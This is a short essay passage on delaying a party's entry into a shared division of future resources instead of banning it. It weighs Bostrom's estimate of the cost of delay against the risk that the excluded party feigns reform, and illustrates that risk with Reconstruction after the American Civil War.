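Delayed entry has an advantage over a ban when the parties don't yet know which practices are harmful. They can keep the 5 per cent in reserve, learn more, and hand it over without restrictions if the view turns out to be right. If it is wrong, they can use the reserve themselves. Waiting need not lose much value, even on a view that counts every life lost through delay. Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, waiting a thousand years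 would lose about a millionth of the future's value.

The excluded party has to trust the others to give up the reserve after controlling it for centuries. If it expects to grow weaker, it may prefer to fight immediately. The others also need some way to tell whether the excluded party has changed, and it will have a strong incentive to appear reasonable until it gets its share. After the American Civil War, Congress made most of the defeated southern states accept equal citizenship for black Americans before they could send representatives again. All the defeated states had returned by 1870. Once federal troops stopped protecting black voters, those states took the vote away from most of them and kept their seats in Congress.
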